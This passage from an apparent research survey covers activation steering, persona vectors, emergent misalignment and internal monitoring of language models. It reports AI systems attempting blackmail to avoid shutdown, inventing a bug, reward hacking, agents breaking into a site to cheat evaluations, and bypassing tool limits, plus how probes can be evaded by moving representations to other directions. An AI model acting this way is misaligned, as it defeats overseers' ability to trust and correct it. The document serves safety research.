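In the logic experiment, steering the models to ignore the meaning of an argument also interfered with their use of facts, which is directly relevant to whether control can be separated from content. Stronger steering sharply reduced performance on factual questions but often affected formal logic less.

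How much steering harms a model's abilities depends on the trait and the method. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by 16 points when steering it toward honesty, but largely preserved the model's abilities when steering it toward compassion. The method was supposed to steer only tokens that looked insufficiently honest, but it misclassified neutral tokens and steered them too.

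Some side effects of steering affect the model's values more than its abilities. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives examples of steered models producing harmful responses to requests that a model fine-tuned on insecure code refused.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. Backdoors are hidden behaviors that a trigger activates. A direction from a probe worked no better than random directions. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss harm to a model's written answers, much as removing the J-space's contents hardly changed MMLU scores.

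Luo and colleagues traced one cause of lost ability and found a partial remedy. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a typical head's attention. Adding a vector *r* to the queries with strength $\lambda$ changes the gap between the scores of tokens *a* and *b* by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_k}}\; r \cdot (k_a - k_b)$$

where $k_a$ and $k_b$ are the tokens' keys. If *a* is a token the model needs and *b* is not, a negative value draws attention away from the useful token. Removing the main directions along which keys differ protected the model's abilities but also removed most of the steering effect. Luo and colleagues instead removed only the parts of *r* that shift attention between important and unimportant tokens, and only in the heads most at risk. This reduced the loss of ability by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect.

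## Personas as a mixture of control and content

Claude 3.5 Haiku normally gives the correct square root of 27, 3√3. When its system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) describes it as a preschool student, it replies that it doesn't know and suggests playing with blocks. In a preliminary look at this one prompt, Anthropic found that "preschool student" activates features for young children and for role-playing as a child, which strengthen a feature for "I don't know". Here the persona, the character the model is enacting, works much like a closed output gate, blocking an answer the model can normally give.

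But the persona also draws on knowledge about children. The preschooler persona does answer when asked for the square root of 25, a question that doesn't activate a feature for difficult problems. And when the researchers strengthened a feature for a child speaking and asked the model its age, it answered "I'm 5 years old!" Like the state that makes a model answer in French, the persona can be control or content depending on the question. It is a control signal when the question is about arithmetic and content when the question is about the speaker.

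### Persona vectors

Much of the research on personas uses a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and that Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. The researcher picks a trait, such as "evil", and writes some prompts that elicit it and others that suppress it. The model answers the same questions under both sets of prompts, and a second model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence. The researcher discards answers that score too low. The persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the two groups of remaining answers, averaged over the tokens of each answer.

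Researchers can measure activations along this vector to monitor the trait, or subtract the vector to suppress it. In preventative steering, they add the vector while fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, this is meant to reduce how much training changes the weights to produce it. Researchers can then remove the vector after training.

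The vectors form early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors still steered the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity with the vectors at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. The traits therefore come from pretraining rather than post-training.

A persona vector is more like a description of a character than a single setting, though. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the evil vector breaks down into sparse features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

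Persona vectors can also affect refusal more than the trait they are named after. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on data that encourages hallucination while adding the hallucination vector. At the highest strength, one set of harmful requests succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% without the vector, but the model still scored 77.3% for hallucination. Its MMLU score barely changed. Part of the drop in successful harmful requests may have come from the vector counteracting the hallucination data, which seemed to erode refusal by itself.

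### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in many fields. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also caused emergent misalignment in a reasoning model. A reward is a number, so it carries little information about how a malicious character behaves, and the model probably had that knowledge already.

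Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, then searched its 2.1 million features for ones that became more active after the bad fine-tuning. The feature with the most control over misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

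The broad character can be partly separated from the narrow habit of writing insecure code. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment to 0.1%, and training on a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. With longer training, however, the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful advice made 17 to 35% of answers misaligned, whereas adding a single feature to Gemma 3 27B made 62% misaligned. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features produced different villainous personas, including one that wanted the world to worship it and one that preached about gender roles. Each feature changed many behaviors at once, as a control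 signal might, but also gave the model a distinct set of beliefs.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. Exposure to villainous content is apparently not enough to make a model adopt the character.

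### The assistant persona

The most important persona is the default one, the helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed an average activation for each. The roles varied most in how much they resembled the default assistant. The paper defines the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles. Steering base models along this axis makes them more likely to produce helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants.

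Models drift along the axis during conversations, especially when users disclose emotional distress or press the model about its own nature. To limit this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading $\tau$ along the axis *v*, scaled to length 1:

$$h \leftarrow h + \max(\tau - h \cdot v,\, 0)\,v$$

The formula changes nothing while the model stays close enough to the assistant. It reduced harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that the formula can stabilize the persona while preserving most of the model's abilities. However, the tests don't measure what the model knows about other characters, which is the content most likely to suffer.

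Distance from the assistant along the axis can indicate that a model has left its usual character, but the new character's traits determine much of its behavior. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon produces more harmful responses.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) reports a similar division among sparse features in Gemma 3 4B. It compares the default assistant with four role-played characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote. One early feature was active in 7.7% of the assistant's samples and 91 to 100% of the role-play samples, but was similarly strong in both when active. Suppressing it together with a related feature made the model stop speaking as the character and talk like an assistant trying to portray one. The two features favor immersion in a role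 without specifying the character, so they resemble a control signal.

Features for concepts such as "dog" or "teacher" mostly appeared in later layers, with 2 at layer 9 and 42 at layer 22. The role-played characters also kept much of the assistant persona. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all five speakers, including the dog, while the assistant's trait features were almost absent from story characters. Four characters in a small model are a narrow basis for a general theory, but this is the most direct evidence so far that a persona mixes control and content.

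The assistant persona also varies with language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and was generally higher for languages with more text on the web. Noise can't explain the low value for Swahili, since two independent Swahili axes had a similarity of 0.886. A signal free of content should vary less across languages. The variation had little practical effect, however, since steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful assistance by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis.

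### What changing the persona does to refusal

Role-playing jailbreaks suggest that refusal depends on persona. When Lu and colleagues asked harmful questions directly, their models gave harmful responses 0.5 to 4.5% of the time. When the prompt also assigned a character likely to comply, the rate rose to between 65.3 and 88.5%.

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) looked for this dependence inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a vector for a "compliant" persona by contrasting instructions to share information fully with instructions to withhold it. They added the vector at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests, then tried to restore refusal in several ways.

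| Intervention | Llama refusals | Qwen refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Also removing the persona direction at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Also removing the persona direction at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Also removing the persona direction at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Also removing a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
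| Also adding the refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Also adding the refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal, but that the persona stops the refusal in the later layers before it reaches the output. If so, persona ranks above refusal in a hierarchy of control.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the table. The researchers add the vector at layer 20, so removing the direction there largely cancels it, and removing the direction at layer 18 is too early to affect it. The pattern across layers is therefore weak evidence about where a model's ordinary persona acts. The instructions to withhold information also included refusing, so the "compliant persona" may partly be refusal with the sign reversed. Its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen,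 but refusal has more than one direction, so these small values don't rule this out.

In Llama, 56.2% of the steered responses were neither refusals nor harmful, so the vector did not simply turn refusals into compliance. Zhong and Li describe such responses as typically incoherent or off-topic. The model's answers to 50 harmless questions stayed coherent with the same vector, so the vector had not broken the model in general. A better test would use a jailbreak that works by assigning the model a character, with no added vector, and check whether removing the persona direction restores refusal.

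### A control state or a prediction about a character

*R²A* (2026) splits the effect of a persona into selection and realization, without assuming that separate parts of the network perform them. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_p P(p \mid x)\,P(\text{answer} \mid x, p)$$

where *x* is the text so far and *p* ranges over personas. The first factor selects a persona and the second determines how that persona would answer. Researchers could accept this formula and still disagree about what a persona is.

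A persona could be a high-level control state, similar to what psychologists call a task set: the configuration of attention, rules and responses that a person adopts for a task. It would sit above signals like those in guided activation and adjust several at once, including the ones for refusal and tone. For example, if *h*(*x*) is how harmful a request seems, the model might refuse whenever

$$h(x) > b_p$$

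where $b_p$ is a threshold that the persona sets. A compliant persona would raise the threshold and leave the judgment of harm unchanged.

Marks and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which a simple "router" chooses among personas. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The router would need to detect the subject without having to store the results of the Games.

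Alternatively, a persona could be content that the model uses to predict what a character will say. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(p \mid x) \propto P(x \mid p)\,P(p)$$

To calculate $P(x \mid p)$, the model needs information about how each character speaks and acts. It needs the same information to produce the persona's behavior, so selection would depend on content.

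Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in this way. As a toy example, suppose a malicious assistant puts security holes in 50% of its programs and a helpful one in 1%. Suppose also that the odds of the assistant being malicious start at 1 to 1,000. Each insecure program multiplies the odds by 50, so two raise them to 2.5 to 1. But if the user asks for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the odds don't change. In experiments that Marks and colleagues cite, adding such a request to the training prompts prevented broad misalignment, even though the code was the same.

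Descriptions of a character can also change behavior without any examples of it. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then responded in German when told to respond as Pangolin. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people, in 100 of which a helpful character gives subtly harmful advice after an insult. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In other experiments, the assistant picked up habits more often from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, while a dismissive persona picked them up more often from dismissive characters. What the model learns about one character seems to spread to personas that resemble it.

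A persona can also influence text outside the assistant's turn. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message about a coin toss, where heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. It chose "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while its base model showed little preference in tests of this kind. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found the same bias in OLMo 3 Instruct, starting at the preference-tuning stage, but at no stage of the parallel Think version. A control state that switched on only for the assistant's turn would not produce this bias, though a more general one could.

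The control-state account best explains whether a model stays in its default character, while the prediction account best explains which other character it adopts and how it then behaves. To test the two accounts, researchers could compute a persona vector for pirates, train the model on documents that describe pirates as scrupulously law-abiding, and then add the original vector. If the vector still weakened refusal as much as before, the persona would affect refusal independently of what the model knows about pirates, as a control state should. If the model became more careful instead, the vector would be working through that knowledge.

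Another test would be to pretrain a model on data with stories about villains filtered out, then fine-tune it on insecure code. Broad malice should be much weaker if it depends on knowing how villains behave.

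## Should oversight target the machinery of selection?

Developers can change whether a model refuses, which of two answers it gives and which character it plays, often with little effect on the facts it has stored. This suggests a policy for oversight, the work of watching a model for dangerous behavior and correcting it. Developers would concentrate on whatever selects the model's behavior and worry less about what it knows. The argument for this policy has five premises:

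1. Dangerous behavior depends on what a model selects as well as on what it knows.
2. Researchers can find the components that do the selecting.
3. These components are compact enough to monitor or adjust.
4. Adjusting them costs less ability than removing knowledge.
5. Readings from them stay valid in new settings, after further training and in stronger models.

Therefore, oversight should target these components first.

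The first premise is the least likely to be wrong. With the same weights, GLM-Z1 told the truth about Tiananmen in English and refused to discuss it in Chinese. But the premise gives no reason to start with selection. If *k* is the chance that a model has some dangerous knowledge and *s* is the chance that it would use that knowledge, the risk is *ks*, and halving either factor halves the risk. The case for starting with selection therefore depends on the other four premises.

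### Reading the J-space during audits

The behavior a model selects can also depend on how it represents its situation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an audit in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to decommission the assistant that day. Before the model wrote anything, "leverage", part of the word "blackmail", "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space, the part of its activations that the Jacobian lens turns into words. The model never attempted blackmail, and its reasoning typically began by calling the situation a test.

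The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens on this theme, such as "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model stated that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this, because its reasoning changed as expected and it treated the shutdown as real. In most of the runs without a blackmail attempt, it declined on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

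The model had read the same emails in both conditions, which supports the idea that selection matters separately from knowledge. But the researchers had removed active content, a representation of what kind of situation this was, so someone watching only for control signals, as defined here, would have missed it.

The lens also picked up deception that the model had not put into words. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase and invented one instead. "Panic" appeared in its J-space at the comma where it made this switch, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add", before its own text mentioned deception. These are selected cases, so they are weak evidence of how often the lens would miss something or raise a false alarm.

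Models that researchers deliberately misaligned allow a better comparison. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the researchers used 40 ordinary coding prompts to compare four stages of its training. When they made the response begin with "I", words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the misaligned versions and almost never in the original. This signal disappeared on prompts unrelated to code. It was already strong after the model trained on documents describing such cheats, before reinforcement learning rewarded any cheating, so it could have been an early warning or just a trace of what the model had read.

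Another model had a hidden aim of pleasing the reward models used in training. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when the user asked it to multiply 17 by 23, but never in a comparison model without that aim. The paper warns that misbehavior a model has practiced enough might bypass the J-space, much as the ability to continue a passage in Spanish did.

### The search for safety neurons

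Work on the components themselves often looks for "safety neurons", but the term covers different things. *NeST* (2026) picks neurons whose activations best predict whether a prompt is malicious. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) scores each neuron by how strongly it writes along the refusal direction *r*. In simplified form, the score is

$$c_u = a_u\,(v_u \cdot r)$$

where $a_u$ is the neuron's activation and $v_u$ its value vector. A neuron that predicts malice may only detect content. One with a high $c_u$ at least contributes to refusal, which makes it a better candidate for a control component.

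*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. To avoid selecting neurons that merely detect things like weapons, it labels prompts by whether the model refused them. But it keeps only harmful prompts that the model refused and safe prompts that it answered, so harm and refusal still occur together in the data. Distinguishing the two therefore depends on the next step, activation patching.

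The evidence is mixed on whether a small set of neurons controls safety behavior. According to *Tripwire* (2026), earlier studies broke a model's safety behavior by removing less than 0.6% of the neurons in a layer. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), the 20 most important safety neurons in Qwen3-4B all lay in the last fifth of the network. Yet switching off the top 50 changed the wording of the model's responses without making it produce harmful content. The most important neuron for harmful requests in general did not rank among the top 500 for prompts about suicide. The study of image models repeats its search after removing the neurons it has found, because backup neurons can take over their function.

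This is a serious objection to editing individual parts. It is a much weaker objection to monitoring, because a signal can come from many parts and still lie along one direction. If component *c* adds $o_c$ to the residual stream, then

$$h \cdot r = \sum_c o_c \cdot r$$

and a monitor only has to compute the left-hand side. A single reading captures the sum even when dozens of attention heads contribute to refusal, as in OLMo. This reply depends on a suitable direction existing, though, and Reblitz-Richardson found none for refusal in gpt-oss-20b. There is also no comparable map of the components that select blackmail or cheating.

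### Neurons and probes as monitors

A monitor can be useful even if nobody understands the component it reads. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and Jacobian lens readings of their outputs. Using these neurons to detect harmful text required no labeled examples or further training. They generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

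Developers who have good examples of a danger should therefore probably train a classifier. Neurons are more attractive when developers have no examples yet, or when an auditor wants to know what a fine-tuned model has learned. Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons before and after fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

Researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, found that classifiers for bioweapons content could do about as well with sparse features as with raw activations. They still considered raw activations a strong baseline, since features add considerable complexity. They also suggested that the classifiers might be worth combining with other safeguards, since the two might fail in different cases.

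Probes can also detect misbehavior for which the developer has no simple word list. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task by cheating. Goodfire built probes that it says can detect the signal in real time and at scale.

But a direction that works for monitoring may be useless for control. In 2024, Anthropic used questions to detect when backdoored models were about to behave dangerously. Harabor and colleagues derived a probe direction from those questions but failed to switch off backdoors with it. A direction computed from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

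Monitoring is even harder when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless actions. Of a million actions, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged actions would be harmful. A developer could use such a probe to choose which transcripts to review more closely, but blocking every flagged action would disrupt a lot of harmless work.

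### What each approach costs

The fourth premise looks strong when judged only by refusal and MMLU, but weaker on broader evidence. Removing the refusal direction barely affected factual scores, and *Tripwire* reports almost no loss of ability from a defense that clamps carefully screened neurons to trigger refusal. However, other steering methods have greatly reduced ability, and weakening refusal in Llama-3.1 damaged its moral judgment.

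Removing knowledge can also do little harm to a model's other abilities, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they filtered training data. A fair comparison would count the legitimate uses each method loses for the same reduction in danger. None of these experiments does that, so the premise is unproven as a general claim.

Targeting selection is most plausible for dual-use knowledge, which serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. Someone who secures a server needs much of the same knowledge as someone who breaks into it. Deleting that knowledge would deprive the defender too, whereas a safeguard on selection can treat the two users differently.

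Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a safeguard of this kind. Both products use the same underlying model, but when a Fable 5 user asks about certain topics, a weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5 drops some of these restrictions for a small group of approved organizations. Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. In November, Anthropic kept the arrangement and invited organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The classifier selects between two models, not between pathways inside one, so this is good evidence for controlling access but not for editing control components.

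The drawback of such a policy is mostly in refused requests, which a knowledge test would not measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the additional safeguards used in production, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested and refused malicious requests least often. If the model refuses requests above some level of apparent risk, moving that threshold will change both rates together. To improve one without worsening the other, the developer needs better information about the user or the request.

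In July 2026, Anthropic announced a way for developers to turn dual-use knowledge on or off as well, by isolating it in separate modules during pretraining. If this works in leading models, a developer could keep the knowledge for approved users and withhold it from everyone else. The fourth premise would then be much weaker, because limiting knowledge would no longer mean losing it for everyone.

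When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards. Leaving knowledge out of the model from the start is therefore a firmer protection than training the model to withhold it.

### Further training and stronger models

A monitor of the components that select behavior may fail as a model becomes more dangerous. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) identified neurons in five coding models that distinguished harmful from benign requests, then tracked them through 600 steps of harmful fine-tuning. The models complied with more harmful requests, and many of these neurons became less active, so a monitor that flagged requests only when the neurons were highly active would have become less likely to flag harmful ones.

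A developer could instead run the same test prompts before and after training and treat the drop as a warning. The study describes a defense called SafeHold, which trains the model on its outputs without targeting particular neurons. After this training, many of the neurons became active again and harmful compliance fell. The study concludes that refusal is more than the on-off state of a fixed set of neurons.

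Representations of harmfulness and truth largely survived training that changed refusal, so readings of content may last longer than readings of selection. This complicates the argument for targeting selection, because if the most durable signals concern what a request means, an overseer should monitor them at least as closely as the components that determine the response.

Training against a monitor poses a different problem. Suppose that a probe reads $w \cdot h + b$, with positive values indicating deception, and that the developer penalizes positive readings during training:

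$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max(0,\, w \cdot h + b)$$

The model could reduce the penalty by no longer planning deception or by representing the plan in another direction. In a toy example, let *w* and *u* be perpendicular unit vectors, and let *b* be −1. An activation of 3*w* gives a reading of 2. If training changes it to 0.5*w* + 3*u*, the reading falls to −0.5 and the penalty disappears, but later layers can learn to get the plan from *u*.

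*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tries to train against probes while keeping the model open to monitoring. Besides single linear probes, it uses sets of 16 at one layer. When the probes are fitted, text from an honest answer has to pass all 16, while each token of a dishonest answer has to fail the one probe assigned to it. This gives the model fewer ways to avoid detection. But 16 linear probes in a space of 4,096 dimensions still leave at least 4,080 dimensions in which activations can change without affecting any reading. The study also uses non-linear probes, whose curved boundaries complicate the geometry. A sensible precaution is to keep some monitors out of training and use them only to check the result.

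Developers can also use training to deliberately change the contents of the J-space. The J-space researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. It then behaved better on uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in its J-space. Removing these representations undid most of the improvement, so they had contributed to it. Without this test, an auditor could not have distinguished an improved model from one that had only acquired reassuring words.

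Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* that models can also partly report and shift their own activations along some directions. Overseers should therefore not assume that a model cannot influence readings of its internal activations.

The main evidence so far about stronger models is that other methods of overseeing them are getting worse. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. This makes internal monitoring more valuable, but it doesn't show that a probe or lens that works on today's models will work on the next ones.

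### Internal monitoring in 2026 system cards

Developers already use internal readings in safety assessments, and Anthropic has published the most detail about this. It tried several interpretability methods as auditing tools for Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of these methods, which trains one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention it.

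Anthropic also suppressed such representations in Opus 4.6 to see how the model would behave without them. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary that quotes the system card, reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behavior, especially cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. Results on other tests changed little. One interpretation is that the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic offers another, that the model recognizes misuse partly by checking whether a situation is a test. In that case, suppressing the representations would make the model look worse than it would be in real use.

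*Section 4b*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated pipeline that monitored the model during post-training by sampling transcripts and flagging strong activity in features for deception, reward hacking and distress. The same project's *White-Box Interpretability* reports that steering the model toward positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering it toward negative ones reduced them. Someone adjusting a model's mood to make it safer could easily have made it less safe.

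Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its activations indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive, so recognizing a violation was not enough to prevent it. The card also reports that the model's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment. Steering against this awareness changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

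The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, reports a measure of the model's awareness of being tested. An investigator reviews each audit transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the interpretability readings connect the awareness to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

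cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior. I.e., a reader learns that it influenced a choice in 43% of transcripts but not whether the model would otherwise have behaved worse. The objection seems right. The blackmail experiment provides the missing kind of estimate for one scenario, by comparing the same prompts with and without the representation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August also lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

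At least one developer uses internal monitoring in practice. Most of this monitoring reads active content, such as whether a situation is a test or an action is wrong, and very little of it depends on locating a separate component that selects behavior.

### Misuse, misaligned action and accidental error

The best policy depends on the threat. For misuse, the main difference is that a user can try again. Suppose that a safeguard on selection fails independently on each attempt with probability *q*, and that the model has the dangerous knowledge with probability *k*. A user who makes *n* attempts then succeeds with probability

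$$P = k\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^n\bigr)$$

The following invented numbers set *q* to 0.01 with the safeguard and 1 without it. Limiting knowledge reduces *k* from 0.8 to 0.2.

| Policy | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Target selection | 0.008 | 0.51 |
| Limit knowledge | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Combine them | 0.002 | 0.13 |

Targeting selection works far better than limiting knowledge against a casual user, but much worse against a persistent one. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can block an account after several suspicious requests, which would limit the number of attempts. Even so, combining the two makes sense for the most dangerous subjects, where few legitimate users need the details. For dual-use subjects such as cybersecurity, limiting knowledge would deprive more legitimate users of details they need, so developers have good reason to rely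 on selection and controlled access.

Limiting knowledge does much less to prevent misaligned action by the model itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The cases identified so far had minimal impact. Filling in forms and shortening links are ordinary skills that a developer could hardly remove from an assistant meant to use the web. Monitoring and adjusting how the model selects behavior is more promising here, provided that monitoring also covers the model's representation of its situation.

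Knowledge still matters in some cases of this kind. Goodfire recounts that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. It might therefore help to keep details of tests and monitors out of a model's training data and out of systems it can access, which is a much narrower restriction than removing its knowledge of computer security.

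When the concern is accidental error, the model should know more, not less, because a model that knows nothing about a dangerous chemical can't warn a user who is about to mix it. Targeting selection can't supply a right answer the model never had, but it helps when the model has the right answer and outputs another, as the small model that answered YES to every logic problem often did.

Some errors are easier to fix from outside the network. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) gave models a record of an event and asked them to choose one of six actions. When the field that determined the action came from a different event, GPT-5.4 mini followed it 95.8% of the time and Qwen3 Max 53.3%. A simple program that checked whether the field belonged to the current event reduced both rates to 3.3%. The fix required no knowledge of either model's internals,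 though the task was artificial because the field practically named the action.

Internal readings can also help identify the kind of failure. If Claude's activations contained no sign that it should not submit the form, clearer instructions or a confirmation step might fix the problem. If they indicated that the action was forbidden, as they sometimes did for Mythos 5's destructive actions, better instructions alone would probably not be enough.
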